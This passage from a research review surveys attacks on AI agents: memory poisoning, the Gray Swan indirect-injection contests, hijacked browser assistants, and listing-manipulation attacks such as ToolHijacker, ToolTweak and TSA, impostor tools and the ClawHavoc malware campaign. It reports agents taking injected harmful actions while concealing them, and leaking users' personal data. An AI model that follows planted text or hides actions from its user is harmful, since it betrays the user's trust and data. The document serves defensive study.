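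The software can record where each note came from and rank notes from untrusted sources lower. Karunanidhi built an open-source memory system that does this, but at its default setting it made no measurable difference. The system ranks notes by a weighted sum of trust and similarity to the question. At the default weights, trust could outweigh a similarity advantage of at most 0.175, but the false notes gained 0.32 in similarity by repeating the wording of the questions.

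Weighting trust much more heavily raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a store where most untrusted notes were harmless. In another store, where the correct answers had come from untrusted sources, the heavier weighting lowered accuracy to 4% because the system no longer retrieved those answers. This is a serious limitation for an assistant that has to remember what it read in emails and on websites.

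The recorded source of a note can also be wrong. Karunanidhi cites Louck's work on "laundering", in which an agent summarises an untrusted page and the software records the summary as the agent's own, trusted work.

### From AgentDojo to public competitions

Early measurements of injection used fixed sets of attacks. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became one of the most widely used. It pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask an agent to summarise some messages, one of which contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. A program then checks separately whether the agent completed each task. Checking both shows whether a defence stops attacks only by making the agent useless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a later contest built on AgentDojo in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both tasks,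 so the user would see the expected result.

Fixed attacks go out of date, however, because developers can train against them and real attackers change their wording until something works. Wang and colleagues add that the user's prompt fully specifies most tasks in such benchmarks. A defence that makes the agent ignore everything it reads beyond that prompt can therefore score well and still fail at the context-dependent tasks people need.

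Public competitions address the first problem by paying people to invent new attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded about 62,000 times (3.4%). Many of these were not indirect injections. In one example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the attacker is the user, who gets a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

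DevContentOps' *AI Agents Crumble Under Real-World Attacks* (2025) gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Both are higher than the overall success rate of 3.4%, so they can't be shares of all attempts, but they suggest that planted text worked better than direct requests.

A second competition, in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues, who included staff of Gray Swan, several AI developers, and the British and American government institutes, reported the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In each scenario, they controlled one piece of outside data, such as the body of an email. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the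 reply.

Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now outdated models. An attack didn't count as a success if the agent revealed it, so harmful actions were more common than successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those.

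Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they needed. A real attacker would often have to guess both. But even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker with many targets. If an attacker emailed 1,000 people with AI assistants and the attack worked 0.5% of the time, it would compromise about five of them. Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and failed at least once in the other 13.

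The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know which model an agent uses.

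Fabricated reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation. This support is modest, because fabricated reasoning succeeded 4.3% of the time, barely ahead of the next two strategies at 4.1% and 4.0%, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists further rounds through August 2026. In October Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people can now do this work. The best performer in the original arena, which opened in 2024, was a Melbourne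 lawyer with a talent for tricking models, but attacking agents takes much more technical skill.

Recent models still differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. In a Gray Swan challenge in November 2026, participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, according to the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan's challenges collect jailbreaks as well as injections, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of 2025.

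### Demonstrations and criminal use

Researchers have also attacked products in everyday use. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Nassi and colleagues in which an emailed invitation let an attacker locate the victim, steal data and turn on a boiler. The University of Washington's browser attacks were also demonstrations.

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that all four, which range from hijacking a browser assistant to poisoning memory, exploit the same flaw. The attack on the browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, fits that description only loosely. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This worked because ordinary software failed to check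 whether a click came from a person, not because the model misread text planted by an attacker.

By default, Claude asked the user to approve the forged task, but in the "Act without asking" mode it carried out the task silently. In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had already limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that the forged click still worked and reported that no patch was available as of 14 July.

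Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were also developing tools to target AI agents this way. The report is evidence of intent, but much weaker evidence of how many people such attacks have harmed.

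## Does the wording of a tool's listing change which tool an agent picks?

The wording of a tool's listing can strongly affect which tool an agent picks, even when no provider intends an attack. The listing is also third-party text, but no one has to sneak it into the prompt, because the agent is meant to read what the provider writes.

### What the agent sees

An agent using MCP receives each tool's name, description and parameter schema, along with the name of the server that offers the tool (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*). The provider's code runs only after the model has chosen a tool.

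The model doesn't see a tool's code, so if two tools are both described as sending email, it can compare only their listings. Such overlaps are common. Li and colleagues used the listings of 367,174 MCP tools from five registries, the public directories where providers publish their tools. After removing duplicates, they found 169 tools named send_email, with 78 different sets of parameters between them.

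### Preferences among equivalent tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how models choose among real tools that could serve a request equally well. They took 50 services from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services that programs can call, and sorted them into ten groups of five by the job they did, such as translation or weather forecasting. Each group had 100 requests that any of its services could handle. The models received every request five times, with the list rotated so that each service came first once.

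A model with no preferences would pick each of the five 20% of the time. The researchers measured how far the actual picks were from an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of picks that tool i received. If one of five tools gets 60% of the picks and the others get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, which means 40% of the picks would have to move to other tools to make the split even.

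Each model's score is the average of two δ values, one for the services and one for the positions in the list. The seven models scored between 0.25 (Qwen3 235B) and 0.38 (GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2). When no service stood out, the models relied more on position. Most of the models favoured the same services, so the preferences of different models do not cancel out across a marketplace. In one group, some services received up to ten times as many picks as others. Many providers charge per request, so their income would differ by a similar factor.

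The models had not tried any of the services, so they can hardly have been rewarding quality. An even split is still a debatable standard, because the services may differ in speed or accuracy. The best predictor of a pick was how closely the description resembled the request, but all seven features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation.

Some of the rest may come from training data. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one service, and the model went from picking that service 0.6% of the time to 12.8%.

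### Edited descriptions

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what a provider could gain by changing only a tool's description. They took 258 cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, each with a request and the one tool needed to serve it. They added a copy of the tool with an edited description, ran each case with the two tools in both orders, and compared how often the model used each version correctly. In the table, a ratio of 2 means the model used the edited tool twice as often as the original.

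| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Asks to be called whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Both of these | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Adds a usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Claims that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Uses a professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
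| Combines several of the effective edits | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the combined edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. It still handled about 81% of requests correctly, the same as when the two descriptions were identical, so an operator who checked only whether tasks succeeded would not notice that one provider had taken nearly all the traffic.

Both models are now old, and Qwen2.5-7B was small even in 2025. In a wider test of ten models, the effects varied a lot. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most sensitive to the pair of claims in the third row. On average, it used tools with those claims 17 times as often as competing tools with other edits or none.

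These edits are of several kinds. A usage example may help a model fill in the fields, a claim of active maintenance would be a good reason to choose a tool if it were true, and a request to be called is closer to an instruction than to a description.

### Praise that contains no information

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested only sales language that makes no checkable claim. In each trial, an agent received a request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one tool. The listings described the same function, and neutral filler kept them about the same length. One listing could also include up to four kinds of praise: superlatives such as "world-class", claims of popularity, endorsement by unnamed experts, and promises of happy users.

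Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Using all four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share of picks from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini, about 43 points each. Wang had set aside three types of task, such as restaurant lookup, until the analysis was final. On these, the gain was 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, which was tested on only two of them. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect on the set-aside tasks, though the test was too small to detect effects below about 16 points.

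Adding checkable specifications to a tool's listing helped it about as much as adding a single superlative. Specifications, such as a weather tool's grid resolution and update schedule, would help a careful buyer. On the task types that were not set aside (11 for nano, three for mini), they added 28 points for nano and 40 for mini, while a superlative added 31 and 39.

BiasBusters seems to contradict this, because Blankenstein and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of promotional words in a listing and how often models picked it. But their 50 real services differed in many other ways, which could easily hide the effect of a few adjectives. Wang's experiment is better evidence of what praise does because it changed only the praise.

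Praise could also make the agent choose a tool that couldn't do the job. In one task, the agent had to send a newsletter to 120 subscribers in a single message. One tool allowed 500 recipients, while the praised tool allowed only three. Across four tasks with numeric limits like this, praise raised nano's picks of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. On the two of these tasks that mini ran, its picks of the inadequate tool rose from 0% to 21%.

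The worst case was a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and in 80% with it. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the required region or language, however much the listing praised it. Wang separated numeric limits from other limits after seeing the data, so this distinction needs to be tested on new data.

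An earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang covered more models. All five favoured sales-heavy descriptions over neutral ones, choosing them from 68% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures overstate the effect of praise alone, because the sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and contained words that suggested better performance, such as "fastest".

### The order of the list

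When Wang gave nano and mini two identical listings, the models picked the first about 86% of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. Faghih and colleagues had found the same bias in older models, with GPT-4.1 correctly using the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

A model's order bias can change direction between experiments. In Wang's exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time. In an order-placing task run by Li and colleagues, the same model picked the first tool every time when the two differed only in their names or descriptions. Wang forced the model to call a tool and Li's group did not, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. An operator therefore can't look up a model's order bias and correct for it.

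### The parameter schema

Li and colleagues found that the schema had the largest effect of any part of a listing on which tool an agent picked, although it looks like the least persuasive part. In August and September 2026, they tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks, such as sending an email or opening a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository). In each comparison, the candidate tools differed only in the server name, the tool name, the description or the schema.

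To separate the effect of a listing from the effect of its position, they used a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices from a list:

Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

The left side is the probability that the agent picks the tool in position i. For schemas, xᵢ is 1 if that tool has the more common form and 0 if it has the less common form. The coefficient β measures how strongly the agent favors the more common form, and γᵢ measures the advantage of being in position i. The sum in the denominator runs over all the tools in the list.

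Suppose there are three tools, only one has the more common schema, and position makes no difference, so the γ terms cancel. With β = 3.82, the favoured tool has a weight of e^3.82, or about 45.6, and the other two each have a weight of 1. The agent picks the favoured tool with probability 45.6 / 47.6, or about 96%, compared with 33% if it chose at random.

The value 3.82 is the median size of the schema effects that were clearly different from zero. For server names the median was 1.48, at which the favoured tool would be picked about 69% of the time. Tool names rarely mattered, but descriptions that explained the parameters often helped. Position can offset part of a better schema's advantage. If one rival had a γ of 2 because it came first, the tool with the better schema would be picked about 84% of the time.

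The models mostly picked tools with separate input fields over tools that took a single object containing all the inputs. Field names also affected their choices. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id", the models picked that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1% to 10% of the time. Renaming the field to "receiver" instead made little difference for most models.

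This looks more like a reasonable inference than an arbitrary preference, because "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier and the user had supplied an email address. The penalty nearly disappeared when both tools had a short explanation of each field. The wording of the request also mattered. When the user gave the owner and repository as a single path, the preference for separate fields weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen.

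An agent can make a reasonable inference from a tool's listing and still pick the wrong tool. Some requests asked the agent to copy in a second person, and only one of two tools had a CC field. All five models chose that tool every time when its recipient field had the ordinary name. When the field was called "recipient_id", GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose the tool only 53% to 67% of the time, and otherwise picked the one that could not copy in the second person.

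Blankenstein and colleagues had found that parameters mattered least, but in that test they scrambled only the explanations of the parameters and did not rename or regroup the fields. The two results are therefore compatible.

Li's group used short requests written by another model and never ran the tools, so agents couldn't learn from failed calls. None of these four studies tested the current flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Larger Qwen models showed less bias in BiasBusters, so flagships may do better, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were sensitive to field names, which suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem.

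### What registries can do

A registry could require providers to state each tool's limits in separate fields, and could hide their sales text from the agent. Wang tested this with praise in the listing of the tool whose numeric limit was too small. Nano picked the adequate tool 49% of the time with prose listings, 75% with fields plus sales text, and 88% with fields alone. For mini the figures were 89%, 87% and 100%, so only removing the sales text helped it. Without praise, nano had already picked the adequate tool 84% of the time with prose listings, so the fields helped it mainly by weakening the effect of the praise.

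Warnings and labels caution the agent about the sales text without removing it. Wang's exploratory experiment tested three versions, and the table shows how many percentage points each one added to or subtracted from the sales-heavy tool's share of selections.

| Model | "Sponsored" label | Three-star "commercial partner" rating | Warning in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3 | −13 | +1 |
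| o4-mini | −34 | −42 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −26 | −32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −27 | −13 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −29 | −15 | −12 |

The label failed on DeepSeek, and the warning failed on every model except Claude. Even with the label, four of the five models picked the sales-heavy tool more than half the time. The experiment covered only three kinds of consumer task, chosen partly because earlier runs had shown large effects on them. When Wang allowed for differences between tasks, several of the reductions were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

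Shuffling the list of tools takes little compute and gives every provider the same chance of coming first. This makes the competition fairer on average, but a user may still get a worse tool because it happened to be at the top.

Blankenstein and colleagues took the final choice away from the agent. A small model first removes the tools that cannot serve the request, and the software then picks one of the rest at random. This cut the bias of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.380 to 0.094. The filter almost never let through an unsuitable tool, though it dropped about 11% of the suitable ones. But random selection doesn't account for differences in quality, and a provider could raise its chances of being picked by listing the same tool several times.

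Even if sales text were hidden, schemas would still affect the agent's choice, because the agent needs them to call tools. A registry could rewrite schemas in a standard form or withhold them until the agent has chosen a tool, but neither Wang nor Li and colleagues tested these measures.

Someone also has to check that the fields are true. Under Anthropic's *Review criteria* for its connector directory, each submission is scanned automatically and then normally appears as a "Community" listing. Reviewers test every tool only for "Verified" listings. Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents a record of each tool's past behavior, gathered from other agents. Agents could then choose tools based on what they do, but dishonest providers would have a reason to fake the record.

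### Where promotion ends and manipulation begins

Providers have good reasons to write for agents. Anthropic advises developers to design tools for agents instead of writing them as they would for other programmers. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a server whose description met a standard for accuracy, completeness and brevity received 72% of the picks among functionally equivalent servers, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Clear writing can therefore produce a large jump in picks, so such a jump is not evidence of manipulation.

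Companies that run tool directories have rules on accuracy and fair competition. Anthropic's policy for its MCP directory was that descriptions must "precisely match actual functionality" and should not cause conflicts with other servers. OpenAI, whose *Plugin guidelines* cover everything in the ChatGPT Directory, tells developers to avoid promotional or comparative tool names, giving "best" and "pick_me" as examples. As of April 2026, its rules also barred descriptions that favour or disparage other apps. Several of Faghih and colleagues' most effective edits would break these rules.

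Judgment integrity offers a more general test, which is whether the added text would change a correct reasoner's choice. An explanation that "recipient_id" takes an email address passes because the agent needs that information, while "world-class" fails. A request to be called whenever possible is better treated as an injected instruction, since it makes no claim about the tool. A claim that the tool is actively maintained is harder to classify, because it would be relevant if true, but the agent can't check it and a dishonest provider can easily make it.

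Puffery of this sort is common in advertising to people. It harms the user when it leads the agent to pick a worse tool, as with the 5 MB file limit. If the two tools are equivalent, the user loses nothing when praise breaks the tie, although the other provider loses business.

It also ignores what happens when every provider adds praise, which Wang models as a prisoner's dilemma. Each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if all of them add it, their shares return to where they started and the cost of writing it is wasted. With two providers and an agent like nano, praise remains worthwhile until it costs 92% of what a provider would earn from an equal share of the traffic. A provider that refused to add praise on principle would lose most of its traffic, so voluntary restraint is unlikely to last.

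A malicious provider can also copy the clearest schema and the plainest description in the registry, and every word may be true of what the tool appears to do. The listing would pass both the directories' wording rules and the test of judgment integrity, because the deception is in code that the agent never sees.

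## How do attackers get an agent to pick their tool?

A provider with harmful code still has to get the agent to run it. An agent with access to thousands of tools usually can't fit all their listings into one prompt, so a search program narrows them down first. In that case, both the search program and the model have to select the attacker's listing.

### Retrieval and selection

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes tool selection as two steps and presents ToolHijacker, an attack on both.

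In the first step, a program called a retriever finds the k listings that most resemble the user's request:

D_k = Top-k over d in D of Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))

Here q is the request and D is the whole library of listings. The encoders f_q and f_d turn the request and each listing into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and Sim measures how close two vectors are. In the second step, the model E reads the request and the k listings and picks one tool, d*:

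d* = E(q, D_k)

The model never sees a listing outside the top k. For an attacker with the listing d_t, the chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(d_t ∈ D_k) × P(d* = d_t | d_t ∈ D_k)

or the chance that the retriever returns the listing, times the chance that the model picks it once it has been returned.

ToolHijacker's tool descriptions have two parts, one to get the tool retrieved and one to get it selected. Shi and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested 100 requests for the same task on GPT-4o. With both parts, the retriever always returned the tool and the model picked it 99% of the time. With only the retrieval part, the retriever still always returned the tool, but the model picked it just 5% of the time. With only the selection part, the retriever returned the tool for 65% of requests and the attack succeeded for 63%. The model therefore picked the tool about 97%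 of the time when it was retrieved (0.63 / 0.65), so most of the failures came from retrieval.

Crude injections did badly on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 ordinary tools. A description that simply ordered the model to choose the tool succeeded 4% of the time, and the best of five handwritten injections succeeded 32% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute these low rates to the retriever, which seldom returns text that has little to do with the request.

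Agents with few tools can skip retrieval and put every listing in the prompt, which makes the first factor equal to one. The other attacks compared below were tested this way, so their success rates leave out the risk that the listing never reaches the model. All the experiments also start with the malicious tool already available to the agent.

### Optimising a listing on a stand-in system

ToolHijacker assumes an attacker who cannot see the victim's requests, other tools, retriever or model. The attacker knows only which task to target, such as weather forecasts, and builds a stand-in for the rest. In the main experiments, this stand-in consisted of five sample requests written by a language model, a few competing tool listings for each request, and a freely available model in the role of the agent.

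The retrieval part of the description summarises what the sample requests have in common, so that it resembles real requests for the same task. For the selection part, one model proposes several versions, and the stand-in agent chooses between the attacker's tool and its rivals with each version. The attacker keeps the versions that get the tool chosen most often and has the first model revise them, until one gets it chosen for all five requests. A second form of the attack replaces individual tokens instead, using the gradients of an open model to find changes that make the tool more likely to be chosen.

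A listing made this way can work on a system the attacker has never touched, because different systems have learned similar things. Shi and colleagues argue that retrievers overlap in which texts they treat as similar, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured the same services. With Llama 3.3 70B as the stand-in, ToolHijacker succeeded on MetaTool in 96.43% of attempts against GPT-4o, 92.43% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83.43% against Claude 3 Haiku, averaged over seven tasks with 100 new requests each. On ToolBench, which has 9,650 ordinary tools, the retriever returned the single malicious listing 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 85% of attempts.

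ToolHijacker transferred less reliably in a later test. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) ran it on tools they collected from real MCP platforms. The attack succeeded 75% of the time on the stand-in model and 81% on GPT-5, but only 43% on a Qwen coding model. They conclude that the attack's tool listings fit the stand-in too closely.

### How the attacks compare

Three other attacks also use a language model to rewrite a listing and keep the versions that work. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) consider a legitimate provider who wants to take business from competitors. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the attacker write the parameter schema as well as the name and description. Dai and colleagues designed their own attack, TSA, to produce listings that also look harmless to people and scanners.

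| Attack | What the attacker can see | How the listing improves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | Nothing of the victim's system | Separate text for retrieval and selection | 96.43% on MetaTool against GPT-4o |
| ToolTweak | Competing listings, sample requests and usage statistics | Ten rounds of rewriting the name and description | From about 20% to 81.6% on DeepSeek, and to between 34% and 74% on five other models |
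| Attractive Metadata Attack | Public examples, plus the agent's field and tools in the stronger version | Batches of new listings, with the best used to write the next batch | 81% to 95% in the stronger version, 23% to 83% otherwise |
| TSA | Public examples of tools | Rewriting guided by past successes and failures, with a preference for natural text | 74% to 92% on models not used to write the listings |

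The highest figures overstate how well some of these attacks usually work. ToolTweak's 81.6% comes from the most susceptible of six models, in a test where that model also wrote the listings. The researchers also tested a fixed suffix of praise from Faghih and colleagues' work, which did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models. The suffix averaged about 65%, against 56% for ToolTweak, and reached 89.5% on Grok 3 Mini, against 50.7%. An attacker who only wants their tool picked more often may therefore not need optimisation.

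The success of the Attractive Metadata Attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Mo and colleagues built agents for ten lines of work, such as portfolio management. An attacker who knew the agent's field and tools got GPT-4o-mini to call the malicious tool 81% of the time. With one general-purpose tool listing for all fields, the rate fell to 23% for GPT-4o-mini but was still 83% for Gemma 3 27B. Their measure counts any call to the attacker's tool, so it is more lenient than ToolHijacker's, which requires the agent to choose only that tool.

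Dai and colleagues ran the only direct comparison of the three attacks, with ten tools in the prompt and Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. On MetaTool, TSA succeeded 88% of the time, ToolHijacker 83% and the Attractive Metadata Attack 54%. On their own benchmark, the rates were 89%, 75% and 73%. All three attacks worked more than half the time, but their ranking is less certain because Dai's group invented TSA and may have tuned it more carefully than the others.

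TSA's success rate fell to 80% when the agent chose among 20 tools, and to 76% when three honest tools could serve the request. Publishing three malicious tools raised it to 95%. Optimising a listing took about four and a half minutes per task and has to be done only once. GPT-5, the strongest model in these experiments, was no safer than the others, with attacks succeeding 92% of the time on one benchmark and 90% on the other. None of the four groups tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

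### Impostors

When Gemini, one of Sneh and colleagues' attacking models, could not raise its tool's share of picks, it sometimes copied a competing tool's name. The software did not allow duplicate names, so it rejected the copy. But MCP requires names to be unique only within a single server, so two servers connected to the same agent can both offer a tool called data_fetch_and_store.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, call the resulting failure tool-provider misbinding. The user's request is meant for one provider, but the agent calls a tool from another. The attacker only needs to run a second server that the agent can see.

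The researchers gave five models a genuine tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and an impostor. They varied the impostor's name, its description and whether its schema accepted the inputs the task required. Each model made 50 attempts per combination, with ten wordings of the request. The table shows how often the agent called the impostor and, in brackets, the share of attempts in which it asked the user to decide.

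| Impostor's listing | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied name only | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (20%) | 2% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Copied name and description | 0% (22%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (46%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Copied name and description, suitable schema | 6% (94%) | 100% (0%) | 84% (16%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Unrelated name, claims of approval, suitable schema | 0% (22%) | 50% (0%) | 42% (56%) | 4% (0%) | 20% (0%) |

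As in Li and colleagues' experiments on ordinary listings, the schema mattered a great deal. Copying a tool's name and description had no effect when the schema required unrelated inputs. Banning duplicate names would not be enough, because in the last row four of the models sometimes called a tool with an unrelated name if it was described as officially approved. GPT-5.4's 4% in that row depended on the name used, and its average over five different unrelated names was 25%.

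The three rates of 100% are odd, because an agent choosing at random between two listings that look alike should pick the genuine tool about half the time. Something other than the wording probably decided these cases, such as the order of the tools or how the software handles two tools with the same name. The result still shows that the agent had no reliable way to tell the providers apart. Five of the ten requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, yet these three models called the impostor every time.

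Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user, which prevents a silent mistake, but the user may have to choose between two identical descriptions. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool to a verified provider, for example with a signed list of the provider's tools that the agent's software checks before a call. Developers of software packages adopted similar measures after attackers exploited familiar package names. Signatures would stop impostors but not a dishonest new provider with an attractive listing, because they only verify identity. The experiment covers only one task, and the rates could be quite different for others.

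### Defences that examine the text

Researchers have tried several prompt-injection defences against these attacks, mostly with poor results. StruQ trains a model to follow only the instructions in a part of the prompt reserved for trusted text. SecAlign trains a model to prefer safe responses over ones that obey an injection. Shi and colleagues tested a model with each defence on MetaTool, and ToolHijacker succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ and 96.71% against SecAlign. On ToolBench, the rates were 92.71% and 90.43%.

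They explain that the malicious descriptions contain no obvious instructions, only text about the task and the tool. Both defences teach a model to ignore orders in data, but it can't ignore the listings, because the user's request requires it to compare them. This makes the attack largely a failure of judgment integrity. Dai and colleagues, however, found that ToolHijacker's descriptions contained conspicuous commands to select the tool. A language model that they asked to look for malicious listings flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's and none of TSA's. Across five detectors, including four made for MCP, the highest detection rate for TSA was 4.25%.

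In known-answer detection, a defender tells a model to repeat a secret phrase while it reads the suspect text. If the model fails, the text probably contains a competing instruction. This method missed every ToolHijacker listing, perhaps because the listings contain no instructions that conflict with the test.

Perplexity filters flag text that a language model rates as unlikely, as machine-optimised strings often are. Shi and colleagues' most sensitive filter, which checks a few words at a time, missed six of the seven listings on MetaTool that ToolHijacker had produced without gradients, a rate of 85.71% from a very small sample. It caught three of the seven made with gradients, because changing single tokens leaves less natural text.

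Sneh and colleagues found that a perplexity filter could even penalise honest providers. ToolTweak's descriptions had lower perplexity on average than the originals, because a language model had written them in fluent prose. They were also much longer, and checking perplexity and length together separated most of them from the originals. An attacker who knew about this check could write shorter descriptions.

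Paraphrasing did somewhat better. Before the agent chooses, a model rewrites every description in neutral language. On Grok 3 Mini, this cut the selection rate for a tool with the fixed suffix of praise from 89% to 23%, close to the 20% expected by chance. ToolTweak's rate fell less, from 82% to 49% on DeepSeek and from 74% to 63% on GPT-OSS. When the attacker optimised the listing against an agent that used paraphrasing, the rate on DeepSeek rose to 60%. The attack probably still works partly because the defence leaves the tools' names unchanged. Some of the persuasion may also come from claims about what the tool does, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep.

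Mo and colleagues tested two defences that don't change the tool listings. Rewriting the user's request had almost no effect on their attack, unsurprisingly, since the attack isn't in the request. Adding a warning about suspicious tools to the system prompt lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7 percentage points when the attacker knew the agent's field, and by 6 to 22 points otherwise.

### What a malicious tool can do

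Once the agent calls the tool, the attacker receives the arguments the agent fills in. Mo and colleagues' malicious tools asked for personal details in their parameters. The agents had access to fictional user profiles containing 11 kinds of information, including names, addresses and phone numbers, and their system prompts forbade them to disclose any of it. GPT-4o-mini called the tool in 81.4% of cases, and the leakage score was 81.1%, so an agent that called the tool nearly always handed over the data. The agents were somewhat more careful with credit card numbers. GPT-4o-mini still completed 86% of its ordinary tasks, and the other three models completed at least 97%, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

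A tool installed on the user's computer can do much more. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalTool* that it inherits the agent's access to files, which often include the agent's memory, private documents and passwords. The 13 kinds of harm they list include sending files or credentials to the attacker, planting false records in the agent's memory, deleting data, downloading further code, using up the computer's processing power and encrypting files. Conventional malware often has to exploit a flaw to get this access, but a malicious tool gets it because the user installed it and the agent runs it as part of an ordinary task.

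Hu and colleagues had coding models write working malicious tools for one to three cents each, even with models trained to refuse such requests, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also hid malicious functions in 5,727 real tools. Both general malware scanners and scanners made for agent tools missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. When a tool runs on its provider's own server, a registry may have no code to scan. Confining a tool while it runs limits the damage even if nobody has recognised it as malicious.

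### ClawHavoc

The largest known campaign of this kind focused on getting malicious tools installed. OpenClaw's add-ons, called "skills", are packages of written instructions that often include code. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341, about one in eight, were malicious and that 335 of those seemed to come from one campaign.

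The attackers wrote professional-looking documentation with a prerequisites section that told the reader to install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The campaign's skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 others with names that a user might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

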